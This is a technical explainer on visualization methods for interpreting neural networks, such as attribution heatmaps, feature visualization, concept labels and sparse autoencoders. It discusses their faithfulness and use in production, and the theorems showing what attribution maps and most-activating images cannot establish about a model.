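# Visualization explanations of neural networks: faithfulness to the model and use in production

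## Kinds of visualization and the two demands on them

A visualization explanation is a picture meant to explain what a neural network computes. The most familiar kind is the heatmap. If an image classifier labels a photograph "labrador retriever", the heatmap is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the photograph that mattered for that answer. Other visualizations describe the network itself rather than one answer. They show synthetic images that activate a single internal part as strongly as possible, real inputs that activate the same part, or the names of concepts it appears to detect. Researchers developed most of these methods between 2013 and 2018 for networks that classify photographs, and have since applied them to medical scans, text and large language models.

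People want such pictures because a developer can inspect every one of a network's millions or billions of weights without learning why it labeled a particular scan "diseased". Training adjusts these weights automatically until the network's answers come out right. A picture that matches the network's computation could reveal that a classifier relies on the wrong part of the image, or help a doctor decide when to overrule it, while one that only looks right could hide the flaw or mislead the doctor. The pictures therefore need to match what the network computes, and to remain accurate and helpful once the network serves real users, whose data differ from the curated sets on which most of the methods were built.

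### Units, layers and activations

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before it by learned weights, adds them up and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. A common one is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Each resulting number is the activation of one neuron for a given input.

Image networks run each detector at every position in the image, so a layer's output forms a block of numbers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes this block as a cube, with two axes for position and a third for the channel, which is the detector that produced the number. A unit is one neuron or one channel. The final layer gives one score per class.

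Most of the methods below rely on the gradient, the rate at which an output changes when an input value changes slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes the gradient for every pixel in one backward pass through the network.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map needs a model, one input and usually a class of interest, and gives each part of the input a score. The simplest version comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They start from a linear classifier, where the weight on each pixel plainly measures how much that pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the class score $S_c$:

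$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max_{k}\,|w_{ijk}|$$

At each pixel $(i,j)$, the map $M$ shows the largest absolute gradient among the colour channels $k$. A small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot.

"Small" is the catch. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable network that shows why:

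$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

This function rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so a gradient map marks $x$ as irrelevant. But $x$ is the only input, and setting it to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. The gradient is 0 because the function has saturated, meaning $x$ is already large enough that small changes to it don't affect the output.

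Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, which stands for the absence of any signal, to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with baseline 0, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 along the first half and 0 along the second, so the average slope is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. That equals $f(2) - f(0)$. Integrated Gradients attributions always sum to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

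Two standard methods, the gradient and Integrated Gradients, give 0 and 1 respectively for the same simple function, and neither result comes from a bug. The gradient measures how the output responds to a small change at $x = 2$. Integrated Gradients measures how much of the output $x$ accounts for compared with a baseline of $x = 0$. If the baseline is 1 instead, Integrated Gradients also gives 0, because $f(1) = f(2)$.

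Someone has to choose that baseline. For photographs the usual choice is a black image, though Sundararajan and colleagues note that an image of pure noise signifies the absence of objects just as well. With more than one input, someone must also choose how to divide the credit among them. For example, suppose the function is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is $(0, 0)$ and the input is $(1, 3)$. Integrated Gradients credits the whole change to $x_1$. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics, which averages over every order in which the inputs could switch from baseline to actual value, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

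Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every attribution method depends on a choice of what to compare the input with, and that the question of which of two maps is correct is usually ill-posed until someone states that choice. Later proofs turn this into formal limits on what a map can establish.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Channels there tend to respond to object parts and still carry information about position. Write $A^k$ for the grid of activations of channel $k$, $A^k_p$ for its value at grid position $p$, $y^c$ for the class score and $Z$ for the number of positions:

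$$g_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_p}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k g_k A^k\Big)$$

The first formula sets each channel's weight to its average gradient. The second adds the channels up with those weights and discards negative values, which tend to belong to other classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covers the cat and the "dog" map covers the dog. Each map is a coarse grid, 14 × 14 for the networks in the paper. Software interpolates those 196 values to cover the whole photograph, which produces most of the smooth shading that viewers see.

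*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes occlusion, which involves covering portions of an image and recording how the classifier's output changes. Occlusion tests the network directly instead of inferring from gradients, but it requires a separate run for every patch. The score may also fall simply because the network was never trained on photographs with blank squares in them.

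### Pictures of a single unit

Feature visualization starts from no input at all. The procedure picks a unit, begins with noise or a blank image, and changes the pixels step by step in whatever direction raises the unit's activation, while the network's weights stay fixed. For a class score, Simonyan and colleagues wrote the goal as

$$I^* = \arg\max_I\; S_c(I) - \lambda\|I\|_2^2$$

where the second term, a regulariser, penalises extreme pixel values. Replacing $S_c$ with the activation of any internal unit gives a picture for that unit.

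The regulariser determines most of what the viewer sees in a feature visualization. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows that optimisation without constraints produces noise and fine repeating patterns that activate the unit strongly but never occur in real photographs. A readable visualization therefore always reflects someone's assumptions about what an image should look like, as well as the unit itself. Researchers use three main kinds of regulariser. The first penalises fine detail, for instance by blurring the image at every step, but this also removes genuine edges. The second shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns robust to such changes survive. The third and strongest restricts the search to images resembling real data, often with a second network that has learned to generate photographs. This produces the most realistic pictures, but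 makes it unclear what came from the unit and what came from the generator.

Top examples are real inputs from a dataset, so they avoid the artificiality of optimised images. Someone runs the dataset through the network, ranks the inputs by how strongly they activate the unit and displays the highest. But when features usually occur together, top examples do not show which one activates the unit. If every image shows a dog on grass, the viewer does not know whether the unit detects dogs or grass. An optimised image can help, because the optimisation favours grass only if grass raises the activation.

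Each kind of picture can be used to correct the other. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the optimised image for one unit contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. *Feature Visualization* then generated several images at once, with a term added to the objective to make them differ. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which made fur texture a better guess. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

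### Concepts with names

Looking through galleries is slow and leaves the interpretation to the viewer. Concept-based explanations try to replace the viewer's guess with a measured match to a human-named concept.

Network Dissection, by Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, needs a dataset in which people have marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues assembled one called Broden out of several existing collections, with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For each unit $k$ they find the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. The regions above the threshold form a mask $M_k$ for each image, and they compare it with the human mask $L_c$ for every concept $c$:

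$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

The score is the overlap divided by the combined area, with both summed over the dataset. A unit counts as a detector for a concept when the score exceeds 0.04, which is a low threshold, and its label is the concept with the highest score. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks stable. That stability supports using the method to compare networks, but it is much weaker support for taking a unit's label, such as "lamp", literally.

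*Network Dissection* also used human raters, who saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted and judged whether a label described most of them. Among units that people could interpret, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% of labels written by humans. The gap in the first layer arose largely because Broden had few suitable words for simple patterns. For example, a person labelled one unit "horizontal lines", while Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk". *CoSy* (2024), a later paper on evaluating written labels for neurons, lists this restriction to the concepts in a labelled dataset as a limitation of the method.

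TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, lets the user bring the concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, take the example of stripes and zebras. The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network and records the activations $f_l(x)$ at some layer $l$. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, $v_C^l$, is the concept vector. With $h_{l,k}$ for the part of the network that turns layer-$l$ activations into the score for class $k$, the sensitivity of one input to the concept is

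$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

and the TCAV score is the fraction of inputs of class $k$ for which this number is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

A score near 1 for stripes and zebras means that, for nearly every zebra photograph, moving the activations slightly in the "striped" direction raises the model's output for "zebra". The formula counts how often the output rises but ignores by how much, so a concept with a tiny influence on every photograph scores as high as one with a large influence.

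Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields some vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with fresh random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test guards against meaningless vectors but not against a skewed example set. For example, when they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes.

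### Units that respond to unrelated things

All pictures of single units rely on the assumption that the unit responds to one kind of thing. *Feature Visualization* shows a GoogLeNet unit that responds to cat faces, foxes and car bodies. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Its optimised image may show one of these things or a blend. Its gallery may contain only cats if cats activate it slightly more than cars do, and a viewer who takes it for a cat detector will then misread its activation on a photograph of traffic. Network Dissection has the same problem because it keeps only one label per unit.

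Single units still match human concepts far more often than random mixtures of units do, though some match several concepts at once. When Bau and colleagues replaced the units of one layer with random mixtures of those units, preserving everything the network could compute, the number of distinct concepts matched by at least one unit fell by 80%.

For years the leading explanation was superposition: a network with more things to represent than units stores them in overlapping combinations. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that takes the activation vector $a$ of the original and rewrites it as a much longer vector $z$ in which only a few entries, called features, differ from zero. A standard form is

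$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d z + b_d, \qquad \text{minimise } \|a - \hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards having few active features. Each feature gets a gallery of top examples, and typically a language model reads the gallery and writes a label such as "academic citations". The viewer sees this label beside the words on which the feature was active. The label is three steps removed from the computation it describes, and information can be lost at each step: the reconstruction, the gallery and the written summary.

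*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field had misread its evidence and could go back to studying neurons directly. It attributes the muddle in the late layers of GoogLeNet, which it calls InceptionV1, to faults in the architecture and weak tools. According to the essay, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret when the network has ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Its technical companion on language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

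The sparsity figures came from one model, in which the strongest 7.8% of the tested neurons were enough to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Someone who wants to see everything that mattered for a token therefore has more to look at in larger models, even if each neuron is easy to interpret.

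Shone and Dunlap (2026) offer a different resolution in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They accept that neurons fire on unrelated inputs and look instead at what each neuron adds to the model's output. They find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

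That case seems to count more against galleries as explanations than against neurons as interpretable units. A viewer would see nothing in common among the inputs, yet the output is the same word each time. If Shone and Dunlap are right, a picture of what activates a unit gives at most half of the explanation, and units appear polysemantic partly because people look at their inputs rather than their outputs.

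### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that much of the earlier literature conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) makes the same argument about language models in medicine, where a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation without checking it may choose the wrong treatment.

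Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility. Anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation, so nobody can judge its faithfulness by looking at it. Improved performance by users is also weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights reflect nothing about the model's reasoning.

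Some evaluations draw a box around the object and measure how much of the heatmap falls inside it, but this fails for a similar reason. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also highlights the leaf. If the classifier did use the leaf, the heatmap would be correct but would score lower on the box test.

Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. Some tests assume that two models with identical predictions reason identically, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. Others assume that the model reasons similarly when similar inputs produce similar outputs, so the explanations should also be similar. Tests of heatmaps usually assume that parts of the input contribute independently to the output, so erasing the highlighted parts and checking whether the output changes is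 a fair test. All three assumptions can be false for a real network. Any explanation simplifies the model, so there will always be some input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call for degrees of faithfulness, stated for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

The Grad-CAM paper is a useful early example because it measured both plausibility and faithfulness. To test plausibility, Selvaraju and colleagues showed crowd workers a sharpened version of their maps for photographs with two objects and asked which object the map depicted. The workers were right 61% of the time, compared with 44% for guided backpropagation, an older gradient method. To test faithfulness, the researchers compared the maps with occlusion results on 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. This supports their conclusion that Grad-CAM was the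 more faithful method, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, and occlusion is itself an attribution method with flaws.

### What production asks of a picture

A network is in production when it serves real users or instruments instead of a test set. Some of its inputs are then unfamiliar. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) stresses that language models in particular meet situations outside their training data, and that one of the original reasons for studying their internals was to explain or anticipate what they do there. The data also change over time, as hospitals buy new scanners and users find new things to ask. The inputs come without correct answers, so neither the operator nor the viewer knows which outputs are mistakes. Each explanation has to be produced within the time and budget available for one input. The viewer then has to act on it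 by accepting the output, overruling it, or taking the model out of service.

Selvaraju and colleagues describe a small case where the problem lay with the first of these demands. They trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images per class from a search engine. It did well on further images from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on the test set. Grad-CAM maps concentrated on faces and hairstyles. The search results were skewed, with men in 78% of the doctor images and women in 93% of the nurse images. After the team rebalanced the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%. The heatmaps helped developers who had labelled test images, time to study the maps, and the ability to retrain the model, none of which a clinician has when reading one scan with other patients waiting.

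Visualization methods differ widely in how much computation they need. A gradient map takes one backward pass, and Grad-CAM takes one forward and a partial backward pass. Integrated Gradients usually takes 20 to 300 gradient computations, though Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Activation atlases, which OpenAI built with Google researchers, use hundreds of thousands of examples to map what the neurons of a layer represent jointly. They can expose flaws that should be found before a model is released. One atlas showed that a classifier associated woks with noodles, and adding noodles to the corner of an image made the classifier mislabel the image 45% of the time.

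The viewer's time is limited too. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates that going through the many channels that each slightly affect an output would take hours for a single photograph, and the network in question is small by present standards.

The families also differ in what they need besides the model:

| Family | Needed besides the model | Reference dataset? | Work for each new input |
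|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map, Grad-CAM | the input and a class | no | about one pass each way |
| Integrated Gradients | the input, a class and a baseline | no | usually 20–300 gradient computations |
| Feature visualization | a regulariser | only if the regulariser is learned from data | none; one picture per unit, made in advance |
| Top examples | many inputs | yes | none; one gallery per unit, made in advance |
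| Network Dissection | images with labelled regions | yes | none; one label per unit, made in advance |
| TCAV | concept examples, random examples, inputs of the class | yes | none; one score per class and concept |
| SAE features with labels | activations for training, inputs for labelling | yes | one pass through the model and the SAE |

Some interpretability methods other than visualization also need data. According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), SAEs, steering vectors and probes (small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations) all require either a learned dictionary or labelled examples.

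Attribution methods compute a new map for each input, so new data cannot make the map outdated, although the network may behave oddly on such data and produce an odd map. Galleries, concept scores and written labels stay fixed once made, and a different reference dataset can produce a different explanation of the same unit.

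## Proofs about what a picture leaves undetermined

Viewers use an attribution map to predict how the model would treat slightly different inputs. A loan applicant who sees a large positive attribution for "credit score" will probably conclude that a higher score would have improved the chance of approval. A radiologist who sees no colour over the watermark on an X-ray will conclude that the watermark does not affect the classifier's output. Since 2022 several groups have proved that common kinds of picture cannot guarantee that such predictions are correct unless the viewer already knows a good deal about the model. The proofs apply even to perfectly computed pictures, so better software would not help.

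### Opposite models with the same attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for attribution methods with two properties. One is completeness, which Integrated Gradients has by design. In its general form the baseline may be a whole distribution $\mu$ of inputs instead of a single point, and the attributions must add up to the output at $x$ minus the average output over the baseline:

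$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

The other is linearity, which concerns models that add up a separate function of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f^{(j)}(x_j)$. Feature $j$ must then receive the attribution it would receive if $f^{(j)}$ were the whole model:

$$\Phi_j(f,\mu,x) = \Phi(f^{(j)},\mu_j,x_j)$$

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP is a popular method that divides credit as the Shapley–Shubik method does and fills in missing features with values from a background dataset.

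Together the two properties leave no freedom when a model depends on only one feature. Linearity removes the unused features from the calculation, and completeness then sets the remaining number to the output at $x$ minus the average output over the baseline. What the function does elsewhere has no effect on it. For example, consider these two models:

$$A(x) = x, \qquad B(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & \text{if } x \le 0.5 \\ 2 - x & \text{if } x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

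Both functions equal 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 1$, so every complete method gives $x$ an attribution of 1 in both models. But raising $x$ to 1.1 raises $A$ to 1.1 and lowers $B$ to 0.9. If $x$ is the applicant's credit score and the output is an approval score, the applicant should try to raise $x$ under $A$ and lower it under $B$, even though the attribution is the same.

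An attribution can also be zero when the model does respond to the input. Let $C(x) = 1 - x$ up to 0.5 and $C(x) = x$ after that. Above 0.5, $C$ is identical to $A$, so the two models respond to $x$ in the same way near the input. But $C$ equals 1 at both the baseline and the input, so its attribution is 0. It would be wrong to conclude from this that $x$ has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers drew that conclusion from Shapley values close to zero.

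To turn such examples into a theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is a set $\mathcal{F}^{(0)}$ of models, for instance those whose output rises with the feature near $x$. The alternative $\mathcal{F}^{(1)}$ might contain models whose output falls. The user sees only the attribution, and follows some rule $h$ that converts it into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both are calculated for the least favourable model:

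$$\text{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(0)}} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))\big], \qquad \text{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(1)}} h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))$$

Suppose the rule rejects with probability $t$ when the attribution is 1. Since $A$ is one of the rising models, specificity is at most $1 - t$. Since $B$ is one of the falling models, sensitivity is at most $t$. Therefore

$$\text{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \text{Sens}(h)$$

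Rejecting at random with probability $t$, without looking at the map, gives specificity $1 - t$ and sensitivity $t$. This already reaches this limit, so no rule for reading the map can do better.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove the inequality for any pair of behaviours a user might want to tell apart, under two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood in question. A black baseline satisfies this for a bright pixel but not for one that is already black. Integrated Gradients can't distinguish the behaviours for a black pixel either, because it multiplies by the difference from the baseline and so returns 0 whatever the model does. The second assumption is that the class of possible models contains functions that behave in the chosen way near $x$ and continue outside the neighbourhood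 in two straight pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent these functions exactly.

Given these assumptions, for any behaviour near $x$ and any attribution, there is a model that has both. The proof constructs this model by adjusting the function outside the neighbourhood, just as $B$ rises steeply before its falling stretch to make up for it. The theorem also covers groups of features, so using regions of a photograph instead of single pixels does not avoid it. It does not cover Grad-CAM and occlusion maps, because their scores do not generally add up to a difference in output, but this does not guarantee that they reveal the model's behaviour near $x$.

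Later papers have sometimes misreported the theorem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Sarpong and Commey likewise describe the result as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties together. But Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both completeness and linearity. The theorem limits what a user can conclude from the attributions these methods produce.

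### Averages and trained networks

Requiring a guarantee for every model in a rich class is demanding, since a method that fails on some contrived function might still work on most. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also average over a class too simple for the main theorem, the models $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that at $x = 1$ the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of these models.

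For example, let $n = 2$ and let the baseline be 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. The slope at $x = 1$ is $2a - 1$ and the attribution is $0.36a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ lies between 0.5 and about 2.8, which is true of about 31% of models. However, the proposition's stated condition, that the baseline average of $X^n$ lies between ½ and 1, is too weak. A baseline fixed at 0.8 meets it, but the signs then differ for only about 2% of models. The range of a quarter to a half does hold when the baseline averages zero. The choice of baseline can therefore matter more than the choice between two complete methods, which give identical answers for a single feature.

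Their experiments test the same question on networks trained in the ordinary way. They used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein localisation and abalone age) and three image datasets (handwritten digits from MNIST, clothing from Fashion-MNIST and small photographs from CIFAR-10). For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random seeds. The image networks' test accuracy averaged 99% on MNIST, 90% on Fashion-MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10.

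For 20 test examples per network, the team found the right answers directly by moving one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range, running the network on 20 such copies, and recording the output. They then scored the attributions on two tasks. In the recourse task, the attribution had to show whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it. In the spurious-feature task, the attribution's size had to show whether the output was more sensitive to the feature than in 80% of comparison cases.

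SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all experiments. Three methods that focus on the input's neighbourhood sometimes did much better on tabular data: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs nearby. On images, all the methods tested were close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the tabular networks had learned simpler functions, for which a gradient remains accurate over a larger neighbourhood. Changing the baseline from all zeros to the minimum of each feature generally improved Integrated Gradients, but a user would have had no way of knowing in advance to choose the minimum.

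These results are good evidence that the theorem matters for more than unusual functions, but weaker evidence about heatmaps as people normally read them. The image tests treated each pixel as a feature and changed one at a time, sampling ten pixels per test, whereas a radiologist looks at a patch of colour covering thousands of pixels. One pixel usually has little effect on a convolutional network's output, so many of the correct answers concerned tiny changes. A map could fail these tests and still show roughly which object the network responded to. The tests also did not include Grad-CAM.

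### Questions that do have reliable answers

The plain gradient works for a narrower task, deciding whether very small changes in a feature affect the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently small neighbourhood, a test based on the gradient has specificity and sensitivity of 1, while complete and linear methods still do no better than guessing. This is because the gradient depends only on the model's behaviour near $x$, while Integrated Gradients and SHAP also depend on its behaviour near the baseline, which may be far away. In the example, the gradients of $A$ and $B$ at $x = 1$ are 1 and −1, so the gradient distinguishes them.

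How small the neighbourhood must be depends on the model, though. The functions $0$ and $1000x^2$ both have a gradient of 0 at $x = 0$, but at $x = 0.1$ the first is still 0 and the second is 10. Without knowing how sharply the model can bend, a user can't tell how far from the input to trust the gradient.

For changes of a definite size, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs and looking at the outputs. Suppose the slope of the model never exceeds $L$, and the user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$. With $n$ randomly chosen changes, their test has a specificity of 1 and

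$$\text{Sens} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

If $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the fraction in the brackets is 0.4, and five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For a watermark of ten pixels and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires about 20,000 runs. A developer could do that many once, before release, to check for a watermark already under suspicion, but a hospital could hardly do so for every scan.

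The test also produces no picture. It checks one thing the user has specified in advance, such as whether ten particular pixels matter, and a user with no initial suspicion would not know which pixels to test. Heatmaps appeal to people largely because they seem to remove the need to ask a specific question.

The same limit on slope does not help complete and linear methods. The counterexamples in the theorem can have gentle slopes, and neither $A$ nor $B$ is ever steeper than 3. Knowing $L$ makes repeated runs reliable because each run also gives information about nearby inputs. But an attribution mixes the model's behavior near the input with its behavior near the baseline, and a limit on slope is not enough to separate the two.

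### What the most activating image leaves open

Feature visualization has a different weakness, which is that the viewer has to infer from one extreme input how a unit responds to ordinary ones. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) investigate when this is possible. They treat a unit as a function $f$ from images to activations between 0 and 1. They give the viewer the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with the exact activation for each, which is more than any real method supplies. The viewer can then use any procedure to predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$.

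Guessing the midpoint between a unit's lowest and highest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting activations has a better guarantee. For every unit, there are others with the same lowest and highest activations, produced by the same two images, and any method is wrong by at least half the range for some unit in that group.

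Two functions of a single input between 0 and 1 show the problem:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 0.1x + 9\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.9)$$

Both $f$ and $g$ have their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so their visualizations are identical. A unit like $f$ responds in proportion to how much of the pattern is present, while a unit like $g$ stays near 0 until the match is almost perfect. At $x = 0.8$, $f$ gives 0.8 and $g$ gives 0.08. The viewer therefore cannot tell whether the activation there is closer to the maximum or the minimum, and any prediction will be wrong by at least 0.36 for one of the two functions.

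Knowing more about the unit helps surprisingly little. Geirhos and colleagues work through a series of function classes, from no knowledge at all to a function that never changes:

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can the viewer reliably predict the activation, exactly or approximately? | Can the viewer reliably predict whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
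| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It belongs to a network that minimises average error on some data | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit $L$ | No | Only for small $L$ |
| It consists of straight pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase (monotonic) | No | No |
| It curves only upwards (convex) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant (affine) | No | No |
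| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

To interpret the entry for a limited slope, suppose again that the function goes from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$. If the slope can never exceed 1, the function must be a straight line, so the viewer knows it exactly. If the slope can reach 2, one function can stay at 0 until the midpoint and then climb, while another reaches 1 by the midpoint, so the two differ at the midpoint by the full range. Convexity also narrows the possibilities a little, reducing the guaranteed worst error from half the range to a quarter.

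It is more surprising that affine functions of several inputs are on the wrong side of the line, since they are about as simple as functions get. Imagine an image of two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and these two units:

$$u(x_1,x_2) = 0.9x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 0.1, \qquad v(x_1,x_2) = 0.1x_1 - 0.9x_2 + 0.9$$

Both $u$ and $v$ reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are swapped. But $u$ responds mainly to a white first pixel, and $v$ mainly to a black second one. When both pixels are white, $u$ gives 0.9 and $v$ gives 0.1. The optimised image contains everything that raises the activation but doesn't show which part matters most.

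In this case a regulariser can supply the missing information. With the penalty on extreme pixel values that Simonyan and colleagues used, the task is to maximise $w \cdot I - \lambda\|I\|_2^2$, where $w$ is the vector of the unit's weights. If the pixels can take any value, the solution is $I = w/2\lambda$, which is a picture of the weights, so the images for $u$ and $v$ look different. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make affine units predictable in this way. There is no such formula for the units of a deep network, which are far from affine.

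Replacing the optimised image with the examples that most activate a unit doesn't solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ close to those points, so their argument also applies to these examples. The examples come from one extreme of the unit's range, and most of its activations on users' data will be elsewhere in that range.

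Geirhos and colleagues also show that a developer can alter a network so that its feature visualizations change completely while its accuracy barely changes. They conclude that regulators, and others who did not train the model, cannot reliably audit it using feature visualizations.

People can still learn something from the pictures. In earlier experiments, volunteers used them to guess better than chance which of two photographs strongly activated a unit. Geirhos and colleagues consider this consistent with the proofs, because a viewer's habits of interpretation may happen to suit the units of a particular network. But for every unit on which those habits succeed, there is a possible unit on which they fail, and the viewer cannot tell from the picture which kind it shows.

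### How far stronger assumptions help

Both sets of theorems describe the worst case over a large class of functions. Training produces only some of those functions, and nobody knows how often it produces ones like $B$ or $g$. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this. Their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but estimating how likely they are would require knowing which functions training on real data tends to find, a question they tie to very large open problems in learning theory.

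Geirhos and colleagues tested one prediction of the theory, that units closer to linear should be easier to interpret. For 84 units of an image classifier, they measured how sharply the direction of the gradient turned during optimisation and compared this with how well people had interpreted the same units. Less turning in the first steps went with better interpretation (a rank correlation of −0.36). A second measure of linearity, based on the whole course of the optimisation, showed no relation (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, and it is hardly stronger than that, since only one of the two measures supported the prediction.

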